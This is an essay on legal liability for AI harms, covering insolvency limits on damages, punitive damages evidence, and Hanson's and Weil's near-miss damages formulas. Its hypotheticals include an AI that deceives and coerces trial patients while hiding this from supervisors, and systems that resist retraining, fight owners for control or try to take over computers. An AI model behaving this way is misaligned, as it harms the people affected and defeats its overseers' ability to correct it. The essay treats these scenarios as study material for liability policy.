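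This works even if no judge or regulator knows what a switch costs. The manufacturer knows, and it only needs to expect to pay $60,000 for each injury. Punitive damages would make the result worse. If courts always added $180,000, the expected payment would rise to $240 per robot. The manufacturer might then spend $200 on a switch to prevent $60 of harm, or stop selling robots that are worth more than the injuries they cause.

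### A catastrophe costing €100 trillion

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €100 trillion of harm, roughly the world's annual economic output. The developer has €20 billion in assets and insurance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

The expected harm is €10 billion. But the developer can pay at most €20 billion, so with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, its expected liability is only €2 million. Suppose a €100 million precaution would halve the risk. This would reduce expected harm by €5 billion, 50 times the cost of the precaution. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only €1 million, leaving the developer €99 million worse off.

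The table keeps the probability and the developer's assets the same and changes only the size of the harm.

| Possible harm | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability | Value to society of halving the risk | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €1 million | €1 million | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| €20 billion | €2 million | €2 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| €1 trillion | €100 million | €2 million | €50 million | €1 million |
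| €100 trillion | €10 billion | €2 million | €5 billion | €1 million |

Liability for harm up to €20 billion works as it does for the robot. Above that, the developer's incentive to prevent harm stops growing. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, further harm doesn't affect its finances.

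Damages give a developer especially little incentive to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. If a containment measure costing €1 million would limit the harm to €1 trillion, it would reduce the expected harm by €9.9 billion. But the developer would gain nothing from the measure, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way.

The developer would need to have €2 trillion at stake for the €100 million precaution to be worthwhile. When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose its whole market value, which can be much more than the assets a court could seize. But even if the company's market value were €1 trillion, the precaution would be worth only €50 million to them.

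The developer's incentive also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the probability were 1 in 100, halving it would save the developer €100 million in expected liability, just enough to cover the precaution. A developer with €20 billion therefore has some reason to spend money preventing disasters it considers fairly likely, but hardly any to spend it preventing remote ones.

The developer's expected liability may be even lower than €2 million, because somebody has to sue and a court has to be able to enforce the judgment. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller disaster might leave the legal system unable to function. If that happened in half of the cases, the expected liability would fall to €1 million.

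The calculation shows only that the threat of damages adds little to developers' other reasons to be careful. Their managers and investors would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and customers may leave after much smaller failures.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applies the term "judgment-proof" to anyone who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, though lawyers sometimes reserve it for defendants with no assets. In his simplest example, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cause only $30,000 of harm.

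In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care (*x*). More care lowers the probability of an accident, *q(x)*, though each extra euro helps less than the one before. If an accident causes harm *H*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

*x* + *q(x)* × *H*

Under strict liability, a company with assets *A* that are smaller than *H* can only lose *A*. If it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises:

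*x* + *q(x)* × *A*

It is best for society if the developer keeps spending on precautions until one more euro would reduce the expected harm by only one euro, but the developer stops once that euro would reduce its own expected payment by only one euro. In the catastrophe scenario, *H* is 5,000 times *A*, so the developer will reject any precaution that prevents less than €5,000 of expected harm for each euro it costs.

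Shavell found that a company with very few assets takes no care, and that companies take more care as their assets increase. He also found that companies with few assets engage in dangerous activities too often. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only that $100 million. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to release a model. If the release would earn it €500 million, it will easily accept €2 million of expected liability. Unless the model benefits other people by billions of euros, society would be better off without the release.

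He also shows that the problem is smaller when liability depends on fault, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only reduces the chance of having to pay. Suppose a court would regard the €100 million precaution as proper care. Buying it would save the developer the whole €2 million of expected liability instead of half. That is still far less than the precaution costs, but the developer would now need assets of €1 trillion, instead of €2 trillion, for the precaution to be worthwhile.

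This complicates the case for strict liability, which Weil favours. He argues that courts applying negligence law consider only whether a developer followed well-established precautions, and that these may be inadequate because nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe. Both points seem right to me. A fault rule gives a developer with limited assets a stronger reason than strict liability does to take the precautions a court can identify, but no reason to look for better ones.

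A legal cap on damages has the same effect as a shortage of assets. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) notes that European countries generally combine strict liability with limits on the types or amount of loss that victims can recover. If a statute capped the developer's liability at €1 billion, its expected liability for the catastrophe would be €100,000, however rich it was. The new Product Liability Directive avoids this by forbidding national caps.

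### Why developers do not insure against catastrophe

If the developer bought insurance for the full €100 trillion, the insurer would have to charge a premium of at least €10 billion to break even. If the premium depended on the developer's precautions, halving the risk would reduce the premium by €5 billion, so the developer would spend €100 million to halve it.

But the developer has no reason to buy such a policy. The premium would take half of everything it has, and only €2 million of the premium would cover losses that the developer would otherwise bear. The other 99.98 per cent would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell makes the same point about the person with $30,000, who would buy full cover only by spending seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have borne. He concludes that even people who dislike risk may rationally buy too little insurance,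 or none.

Governments could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful the company is, and to weaken its incentives if they cannot. In the 1986 article, he contrasted safety devices, which an insurer can often check cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which may be much harder to assess. Similarly, an insurer could easily confirm that an AI developer had run a particular evaluation, but would find it harder to tell whether the engineers had taken the results seriously.

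Insurers are also trying to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, available from January 2026, that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. These wordings are optional, so they do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

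The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A policy of €300 million would cover €3 of every €1 million lost in the €100 trillion catastrophe.

Insurers are cautious partly because they depend on most of their customers not claiming at the same time. House fires in different cities are mostly independent. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so a single defect could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

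In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, raises a different problem, the cost of insuring ordinary injuries. Many scholars want strict liability for commercial AI because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have their own insurance. In the robot case, the visitor's health insurer might pay for her $20,000 of treatment. If the manufacturer's liability insurance also covers that bill, the public pays for the same protection twice, through health premiums and the price of robots. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication. Even if it made AI safer, the people it protects would be worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the extra safety was worth to them.

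The duplication is probably smaller in Europe, where public health insurers can often reclaim the cost of treatment from whoever is liable, though reclaiming it also costs money. Geistfeld's argument also has little force for a catastrophe, because neither kind of insurance could pay for it. The argument is a reason to hesitate before imposing strict liability for every AI accident to cover the rare catastrophe.

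### Multiplying damages by 1/*p*

The standard economic case for punitive damages starts from the fact that wrongdoers often do not pay for the harm they cause. Victims may not know who harmed them, may lack proof or may decide that a lawsuit is not worth it. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the injurer pays only with probability *p*, the court should set total damages at the victim's loss multiplied by 1/*p*.

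Suppose one in four people injured by the robot sues successfully. With compensation alone, the manufacturer pays $60,000 for every four injuries, or $15,000 per injury, and spends too little on emergency stops. Damages should therefore be multiplied by four, so that a visitor who sues successfully receives $240,000 and the manufacturer pays an average of $60,000 per injury. The punitive part is $180,000, which is what the American jury added in the robot case.

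On this reasoning, punitive damages do not depend on how wicked the manufacturer was. If every victim sues and wins, *p* is 1, and the formula gives no punitive damages even if the managers knew that the emergency stop often failed. Polinsky and Shavell note the tension with American law, which emphasises how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. They allow for punitive damages to remove the illicit gains that individuals get from malicious acts. But they doubt that punitive damages punish companies effectively, because the cost often falls on shareholders and customers without leading to greater punishment of the employees responsible.

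European lawyers who object to retribution could accept much of this approach, which resembles what Wagner calls preventive damages. A court needs only two figures to calculate the award, but *p* is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a list of the injuries that never led to a lawsuit.

### Why the multiplier does not solve insolvency

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the developer is held liable if the disaster happens, not the 1 in 10,000 chance that it happens. If the developer had €100 trillion and were certain to be held liable, it would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying €100 trillion. Its expected liability would be €10 billion, the same as the expected harm. A disaster's low probability is therefore no reason to multiply the damages.

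Now suppose the developer has its actual €20 billion and *p* is one half, because investigators might never establish which company's model caused the disaster. The multiplier is two, so the court awards €200 trillion. The developer can still pay only €20 billion, so its expected liability is €1 million with or without the multiplier.

The multiplier does help with smaller harms. If *p* is one quarter, a developer with €20 billion can pay correctly multiplied damages on a harm of up to €5 billion. For a harm of €10 billion, the award should be €40 billion, but the victims can collect only €20 billion. The developer then pays €5 billion on average per accident, which is twice what it would pay without the multiplier but still half of the harm. Once the harm reaches €20 billion, compensation alone takes everything the developer has, and the multiplier adds nothing.

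Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the economic literature had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof injurer" as synonyms. They propose separate terms for defendants who avoid being caught and defendants who cannot pay. The distinction matters because a court can raise damages to make up for the chance that a defendant is not caught, but it cannot collect more than the defendant has.

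Allowing punitive damages therefore makes no difference after the catastrophe, when a Californian court and a German one would collect the same €20 billion. Weil proposes imposing punitive damages earlier, after a smaller accident that the developer can still pay for.

### Do punitive damages make companies safer?

Proposals of this kind assume that companies respond to the threat of punitive damages. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, tested this by comparing American states. Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not allow punitive damages, apart from some narrow statutory exceptions in New Hampshire. If the threat made companies more careful, these four states should have had more accidents and pollution than the rest.

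They did not, as some of his main comparisons show:

| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Other states and Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Share of facilities that reduced toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Fall in total toxic releases, 1988–1992 | 32% | 35% |
| Fall in total toxic releases, 1990–1992 | 24% | 14% |
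| Deaths from surgical and medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Insurance premiums per resident | $988 | $1,002 |

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and those that were showed no consistent benefit from punitive damages. Viscusi also ran regressions that controlled for factors such as income and industry, and found the same overall result. He concluded that American courts should stop awarding punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases.

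The study gives some reason to doubt that punitive damages deter, but its design could easily have missed an effect. The four states had only about 7 per cent of the American population and differed a good deal from one another. Nebraska's rate of deaths from medical mishaps, for example, was more than one and a half times Washington's. The comparison group also included Massachusetts, where courts can generally award punitive damages only if a statute provides for them.

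Many companies also sell the same product in every state. A car maker does not design a less safe car for Nebraska, so its cars will be about as safe there as in other states, even if punitive damages elsewhere influence their design. Viscusi partly avoided this problem by studying chemical accidents, which depend on how a company runs a local plant, but an AI model is much more like a car sold nationwide than a local plant.

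The effect he was looking for may also have been small. Even at the highest frequency and average size that Janssen cites, American punitive awards add only about $2,600 to the expected cost of losing a case. The effect of an incentive that small would be hard to detect in a state's accident rate, even if companies responded to it perfectly.

Viscusi also compared states according to whether companies could insure against punitive damages. Deterrence should be weaker where they can, because insured companies have less to fear from the damages. As expected, states that allowed such insurance had more toxic accidents (16.7 per 100,000 people) than states that banned it (10.8). But states with no punitive damages had slightly fewer than either group, which deterrence cannot explain.

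Viscusi disclosed that Exxon had helped fund the research. The company was then fighting a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that he refused to say how much he had received. David Luban of Georgetown University, one of his critics, praised him for disclosing the grant but said research funded by an interested party needs closer examination.

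In *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, Luban (1998) claimed to find thirteen errors in the article. His most basic objection was that punitive damages exist to punish, and that retribution matters as much as deterrence. That may justify the American remedy, but it does little to help people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Eisenberg (1998), in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*, replied to Viscusi in the same volume. In his rejoinder, *Why There Is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (1998) wrote that neither critic had presented any evidence that punitive damages deter. If that is accurate, the exchange left open whether they do, since Viscusi had not shown that the effect was zero.

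### How predictable are the awards?

A company can only take punitive damages into account if it has some idea of what it might have to pay. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt et al., 1997) examined a year of jury trials in 45 of the most populous American counties and found a strong correlation: punitive awards tended to be larger when the compensation was larger. The same pattern appeared in 25 years of awards from California and from Cook County, which includes Chicago. The study found no evidence that juries award punitive damages more often when individuals sue businesses.

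A strong correlation across many cases still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them, and some awards are enormous. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a count of one hundred punitive awards of at least $100 million by the end of 2008. Courts later cut some of these heavily. In 2008 the US Supreme Court reduced Exxon's punitive damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million, partly because it worried that juries were unpredictable, and it relied on figures from an article by Eisenberg, Michael Heise and Martin Wells. The three responded in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) that their findings did not support the court's concern, and that the high and variable ratio it had cited was a statistical artefact.

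The strongest evidence that punitive awards are unpredictable comes from experiments with mock jurors. Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 Texans who were eligible for jury service to judge short descriptions of people injured by companies. The participants largely agreed about how outrageous the conduct was and, on a numerical scale, how severely the company deserved to be punished, but they disagreed widely about the punishment in dollars. In a later experiment, about 3,000 people deliberated in more than 500 mock juries. Discussion tended to push high awards higher. In more than a quarter of the juries, the group's award was at least as high as the largest sum any member had favoured beforehand.

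The participants in these experiments did not sit through a trial, and no judge reviewed their awards. Vidmar (2004) criticised the experiments, which Sunstein and his colleagues had collected in a book. Exxon had also paid for part of this experimental research, so the Supreme Court declined to rely on it in the 2008 case.

Still, if people agree about severity and disagree mainly about money, the obvious remedy is to let them judge severity and use a statutory scale to convert their judgment into a sum. That would also suit European legal systems, where penalties are supposed to be predictable.

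Viscusi's main worry about juries is that they judge a precaution after the accident. Suppose a company could spend $10,000 to remove a one in a million chance of a plane crash that would cost $3 billion. The expected harm is $3,000, so the precaution is not worth buying. But after a crash, a jury sees a company that refused to spend $10,000 to save $3 billion, and may well call it reckless. This mistake would be even easier to make with AI. In the catastrophe scenario, a precaution that halves the risk prevents €5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying for €100 million but not for €6 billion. A jury thinking about €100 trillion would see both prices as trivial.

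### Evidence from other kinds of liability

Companies seem to respond to liability in general, though not always by making safer products. Galasso and Luo review several studies, none of them specifically about punitive damages. One of these found that large American manufacturers with higher expected liability costs between 1980 and 1984 spent more on research and development, unless those costs were very high, in which case they spent less. The researchers, including Viscusi, took this to mean that moderate liability encourages companies to design safer products.

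Galasso and Luo found that when states capped damages for pain and suffering in medical cases, patents for medical devices fell by 15 per cent on average, probably because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits bought fewer devices to help them avoid mistakes. A cap on liability can therefore reduce both the care people take and their demand for safety technology. If that carries over to AI, companies that expect to pay little for accidents will also buy fewer tools for testing and monitoring their models.

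A study of medical implants shows what can happen when a manufacturer cannot pay damages. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued in large numbers. The patients then sued DuPont, the much richer supplier of the raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patents for new implants fell substantially over the next five years. A cloud company that hosts a small AI developer's model might also stop hosting such models after one large lawsuit, even if it won.

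## How would damages for near misses be calculated?

The developer in the previous section has €20 billion, so it could pay the €10 billion of expected harm but not the €100 trillion that a catastrophe would cost. A court would need an occasion to charge the developer before the catastrophe happens, and the near-miss proposals use a smaller accident for this.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some patients become seriously ill and sue. Compensatory damages would cover their injuries. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have waited until it could do far more harm, and its deployers probably could not have been confident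 that its failure would cause no more harm than this. Weil wants them to pay for that risk too, through risk-scaled damages, which a court would measure by the expected harm of the conduct.

### Counting warning signs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula in 2023, in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do. But he reasons that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, such as a system that tries to deceive its owners and fails. If liability increases as an incident gets closer to the disaster, owners who try to avoid near misses will also make the disaster less likely. His formula is:

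*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*D* is the total the owner owes and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. *M* is a fixed sum above zero and *F* is a multiplier above one, both of which lawmakers would choose. *N* is the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
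- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose the clinical trial causes €2 million of harm, *M* is €1 million and *F* is 2. The system acted as an agent, had a wide range of abilities and deceived people, and its owner monitored it carelessly, so *N* is 4. The owner owes €3 million × 16, or €48 million, of which €46 million is on top of compensation. A fifth condition would double the total to €96 million, and all eight would bring it to €768 million.

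Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to use this formula. Hanson wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low, so that people who disagree about the risk could accept it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks such a disaster is much more likely than Hanson does, said he could imagine the rule helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says Hanson also wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts the formula would do so, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide whether a system that helps its engineers write code is "improving itself", and the jury's answer would double or halve the award. Weil also finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every condition the same weight.

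Hanson also does not explain whether *M* applies once per incident or once per victim. If 100 patients each lose €20,000, the owner owes €48 million if they sue together, but €1.6 billion if they sue separately and each claim includes its own *M*. A statute could easily specify which rule applies.

Making the award match the risk would be harder. If the clinical trial system created an expected harm of €10 billion, an award of €48 million would be less than half a per cent of that. Lawmakers could raise *F* to about 7.6, which would bring the award to €10 billion, but a fifth condition would then raise it to €76 billion.

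### Measuring the risk itself

Weil's formula starts from the expected harm. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he calculates the punitive damages for one plaintiff as:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

Here *N* is an amount of money, whereas in Hanson's formula it is a count. The symbols mean:

- *S*: the punitive damages that this plaintiff receives
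- *N*: the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, which the defendant's conduct risked
- *CP*: this plaintiff's compensatory damages
- *CT*: the total expected harm from the same conduct that the defendant could compensate
- *EP*: the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury
- *EA*: the average elasticity for all the compensable injuries

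The elasticity describes how much precautions against an injury also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. An injury caused by deception would probably have a higher elasticity than one caused by a misread dosage table, because preventing deception also makes a catastrophe less likely.

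Suppose *N* is €10 billion, the plaintiff's compensation is €2 million and *CT* is €200 million. Her injury is half as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, so *EP*/*EA* is 0.5. She suffered 1 per cent of the compensable harm, so her share of *N* is €100 million before adjustment. Multiplying that by 0.5 gives punitive damages of €50 million, which is 25 times her compensation.

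If *CT* is the total harm the victims suffered, and the average elasticity is weighted by the size of each injury, the plaintiffs' punitive damages add up to *N*. The elasticities therefore affect how the plaintiffs share the €10 billion but not how much the developer pays. Even if precautions against every one of these injuries would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the ratio for an average injury would still be 1 and the developer would still pay €10 billion. The developer can reduce that sum only by reducing *N*, which is what Weil wants it to do. He notes that a measure that reduces *N* would benefit the developer even if it prevented no small accidents.

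### Actual or expected harm?

Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, but he also writes that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. The two figures differ whenever the near miss might not have happened.

Suppose a near miss that caused €200 million of harm had a 10 per cent chance of happening. The expected harm beforehand was €20 million. If *CT* is the expected harm instead of the actual harm, every award is ten times larger, and the plaintiff in the example receives €500 million.

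| | *CT* is the harm done (€200 million) | *CT* is the harm expected beforehand (€20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Total punitive damages after the near miss | €10 billion | €100 billion |
| What a developer with €20 billion can pay | €10 billion | about €20 billion |
| Its expected payment before the near miss | €1 billion | about €2 billion |
| What it saves by halving *N* | €500 million | nothing |

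Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If *CT* is the harm done, the developer expects to pay only €1 billion for a €10 billion risk. Setting *CT* to the harm expected beforehand corrects this in theory, because a 10 per cent chance of paying €100 billion is an expected payment of €10 billion. But the developer does not have €100 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

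The last row matters most for safety. Under ordinary liability, the developer would reject the €100 million precaution that halves the catastrophic risk. If *CT* is the harm done, the same precaution reduces the punitive damages after a near miss from €10 billion to €5 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, this saves €500 million on average, so the developer buys it. If *CT* is the harm expected beforehand, the damages fall from €100 billion to €50 billion, but the developer goes bankrupt with or without the precaution and would save money only by preventing the near miss itself.

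For a developer with €20 billion, the version that charges too little therefore gives the better incentive. Weil's numerical example also uses the harm done. In it, a hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. Weil does not increase these awards to allow for the chance that no patient would have fallen ill.

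Under either version, a developer's expected payment cannot exceed its assets multiplied by the chance of a near miss. For a developer with €20 billion in assets, that chance would have to be about 50 per cent before the expected payment under any formula could reach the full €10 billion.

### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

Juries regularly estimate compensation, but *N* is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each one, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system was capable of causing it, and another the probability that the system would have caused it if capable. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm gives the expected harm for that scenario. The sum over the scenarios is a lower bound for *N*, since the evaluators will have missed some.

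If an expert thinks there was a 1 per cent chance that the trial system could have caused a €100 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that it would have done so if it could, *N* is €10 billion. If another expert puts each probability at 0.1 per cent, *N* is €100 million, and the plaintiff would receive €500,000 instead of €50 million. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other technical cases, and the jury to choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached.

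The size of the harm is also uncertain when the catastrophe is human extinction. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, says that American regulators value a human life at about $10 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, without counting future generations. Weil notes that American tort awards for deaths tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what life was worth to the person who died.

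Weil would measure *N* by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. A developer that ran no tests could therefore still owe damages for a risk that ordinary tests would have revealed. The accident may help evaluators choose which scenarios to examine, but in the 2024 post he writes that it should not change the probabilities they assign to those scenarios. He is less strict in his reply to critics and in the AXRP interview, saying that the way a system failed can reveal how dangerous it was to deploy. A jury that has just heard how the system deceived sick people would find it difficult to use this information without judging the earlier decision in hindsight.

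The court also has to decide which harms are too large to compensate, since only those belong in *N*. Weil's main paper on the subject used a threshold of $1 trillion, but he understands that insurance policies currently reach about $10 billion at most. He would now start with a low threshold and let the developer prove that it could insure more. If the developer could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary compensation would apply to harms up to that amount.

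Several juries may have to do these calculations for the same system, and the first needs to know *CT* before all the victims have sued. If it assumes €100 million of harm and the total turns out to be €200 million, awards on that basis would add up to €20 billion instead of €10 billion. Weil assumes that the developer would withdraw the system after the near miss, which would make the total easier to estimate, but some injuries take years to appear.

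### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil concedes that plaintiffs could seldom prove malice or recklessness after an AI accident. He would stop requiring such proof for punitive damages and would also make developers strictly liable. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Hanson supports strict liability for a similar reason, comparing AI to dynamite and pet tigers, for which courts struggle to decide what proper care would be.

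Weil thinks courts could extend the rule on dangerous activities to AI without changing much else. Changing punitive damages would be a much bigger step, and he does not expect courts to take it. He would prefer a statute, which could also give developers notice of the rule before the first accident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that a statute could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to someone other than the victims.

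Both of them also want compulsory insurance. In Weil's version, a developer would need more cover as its system gained dangerous abilities, and could not deploy the system until an insurer sold it a policy or its investors put up the money. An insurer would be a useful check on a developer that does not believe its system is dangerous, because the threat of damages does not deter a company that expects never to pay them.

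Weil has continued to defend this approach. *The case for AI liability* (2025) responded to proposals for a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, and he presented the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages at Harvard in February 2026. His main paper, now titled "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", will appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School discusses that paper and a July 2026 manuscript by Weil. Weil argues in the manuscript that negligence law cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because the developer had no available precaution to neglect. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be negligent. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous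 behaviour was impossible to prevent, and he thinks a developer that did so would invite punitive damages. If he is right, some near-miss cases would already meet the recklessness requirement, though probably not those in which the developer tested its system carefully.

### Limits in the US Constitution

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way and that doing so may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has used that clause to limit punitive damages since the 1990s.

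The most helpful decision for Weil is *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, made a false claim to drilling rights to pay Alliance lower royalties. Alliance spent $19,000 defending its rights in court, and a jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times the loss. The Supreme Court upheld the award. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens considered what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had succeeded, possibly millions of dollars. He quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but against whom a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars.

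In *BMW v Gore* (1996), the court kept this idea. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive damages compare with the plaintiff's harm or potential harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. It also held that a state cannot punish a company for conduct that is lawful in other states. This could be a problem for *N*, most of which would be harm outside the jury's state.

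Later decisions make large multiples harder to defend. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It suggested that few awards should reach ten times the compensation, and said that an equal amount may be the most due process allows when compensation is already substantial. A higher ratio may be acceptable if very bad conduct caused only a small financial loss or an injury that is hard to detect. Later that year, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two hotel guests bitten by bedbugs, about 37 times the $5,000 each received in compensation. But the clinical trial plaintiff's loss of €2 million is not small, and her punitive damages of €50 million are 25 times as much.

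*Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) is a more basic obstacle. The court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of *N* is potential harm to other people. If the plaintiff's life is valued at €10 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her has an expected cost of only €1,000.

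Her lawyers could reply that *TXO* compared the award with the full loss Alliance might have suffered, without reducing it for the chance that the scheme would fail. On that basis her potential harm is €10 million, and €50 million is only five times as much. But the company TXO was trying to cause that loss, and a court might not treat a 1 in 10,000 accident the same way.

Weil thinks a statute would deal with much of the constitutional problem because it would give companies fair notice of the rule. Courts have also traditionally given legislatures more freedom to set penalties. In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld a statutory penalty of $75 for overcharging railway passengers by 66 cents, 113 times the overcharge. But notice does not resolve the objection in *Philip Morris* that a plaintiff cannot collect damages that punish a company for risks to strangers. A payment to the state, which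 represents those strangers, would be easier to defend.

### Unreliable juries and good lawyers

Trout also expects courts to estimate catastrophic risk inconsistently and without using all the available information. Weil answers that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average, because a developer decides how careful to be before it knows which jury it will get.

That reply works only for awards the developer can pay. Suppose the true value of *N* is €10 billion, but one jury in four puts it at €40 billion and the others put it at zero. The average estimate is correct, but if the developer can pay only €20 billion, it pays €5 billion on average, half of what it should. The average may also be wrong, because discussion pushed high awards higher in the mock juries described in the previous section.

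His next objection is that punitive damages give developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they may prefer to invest in lawyers rather than safety. The incentive he describes is real. Suppose spending €50 million on lawyers and experts would persuade a jury to reduce *N* by a tenth, saving the developer €1 billion. The developer hires them only if a near miss happens, which has a 10 per cent chance, so on average they cost €5 million and save €100 million. The safety precaution costs €100 million whether or not anything goes wrong, and saves €500 million. Each euro spent on lawyers therefore saves €20, compared with €5 for each euro spent on safety.

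However, the developer can buy both the lawyers and the precaution. Even with good lawyers, the precaution would save €450 million, so it would still be worthwhile. Good lawyers would defeat the proposal only if they could persuade juries to ignore most of the risk, or if juries did not reduce *N* for developers that had taken precautions. The second possibility is more worrying, because the incentive to take precautions depends on juries distinguishing a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 20,000 risk.

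### Catastrophes without a warning

Trout adds that smaller harms related to a catastrophic risk might be hard to find. Weil accepts that his proposal would fail if developers expected no near misses, and *The limits of liability* (2024) lists this among the weaknesses of tort law.

If *CT* is the harm done, the €100 million precaution saves more in expected damages than it costs only if the chance of a near miss is above 2 per cent. Below that, it isn't worth buying, even though it would prevent €5 billion of expected harm. The near miss also has to happen early enough for a court to act before the catastrophe.

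Filan worries that very capable systems would either behave well or do serious harm without anyone noticing in time. Weil suggests reasons why a dangerous system might reveal itself earlier. It might care only about a narrow goal, such as finishing a clinical trial, and not mind if people find out afterwards. It might try to take over computers and fail. It might also act before it is ready because it expects its developers to retrain it and change its goals. He adds that the near misses do not have to happen, since a developer that expects them will already take precautions.

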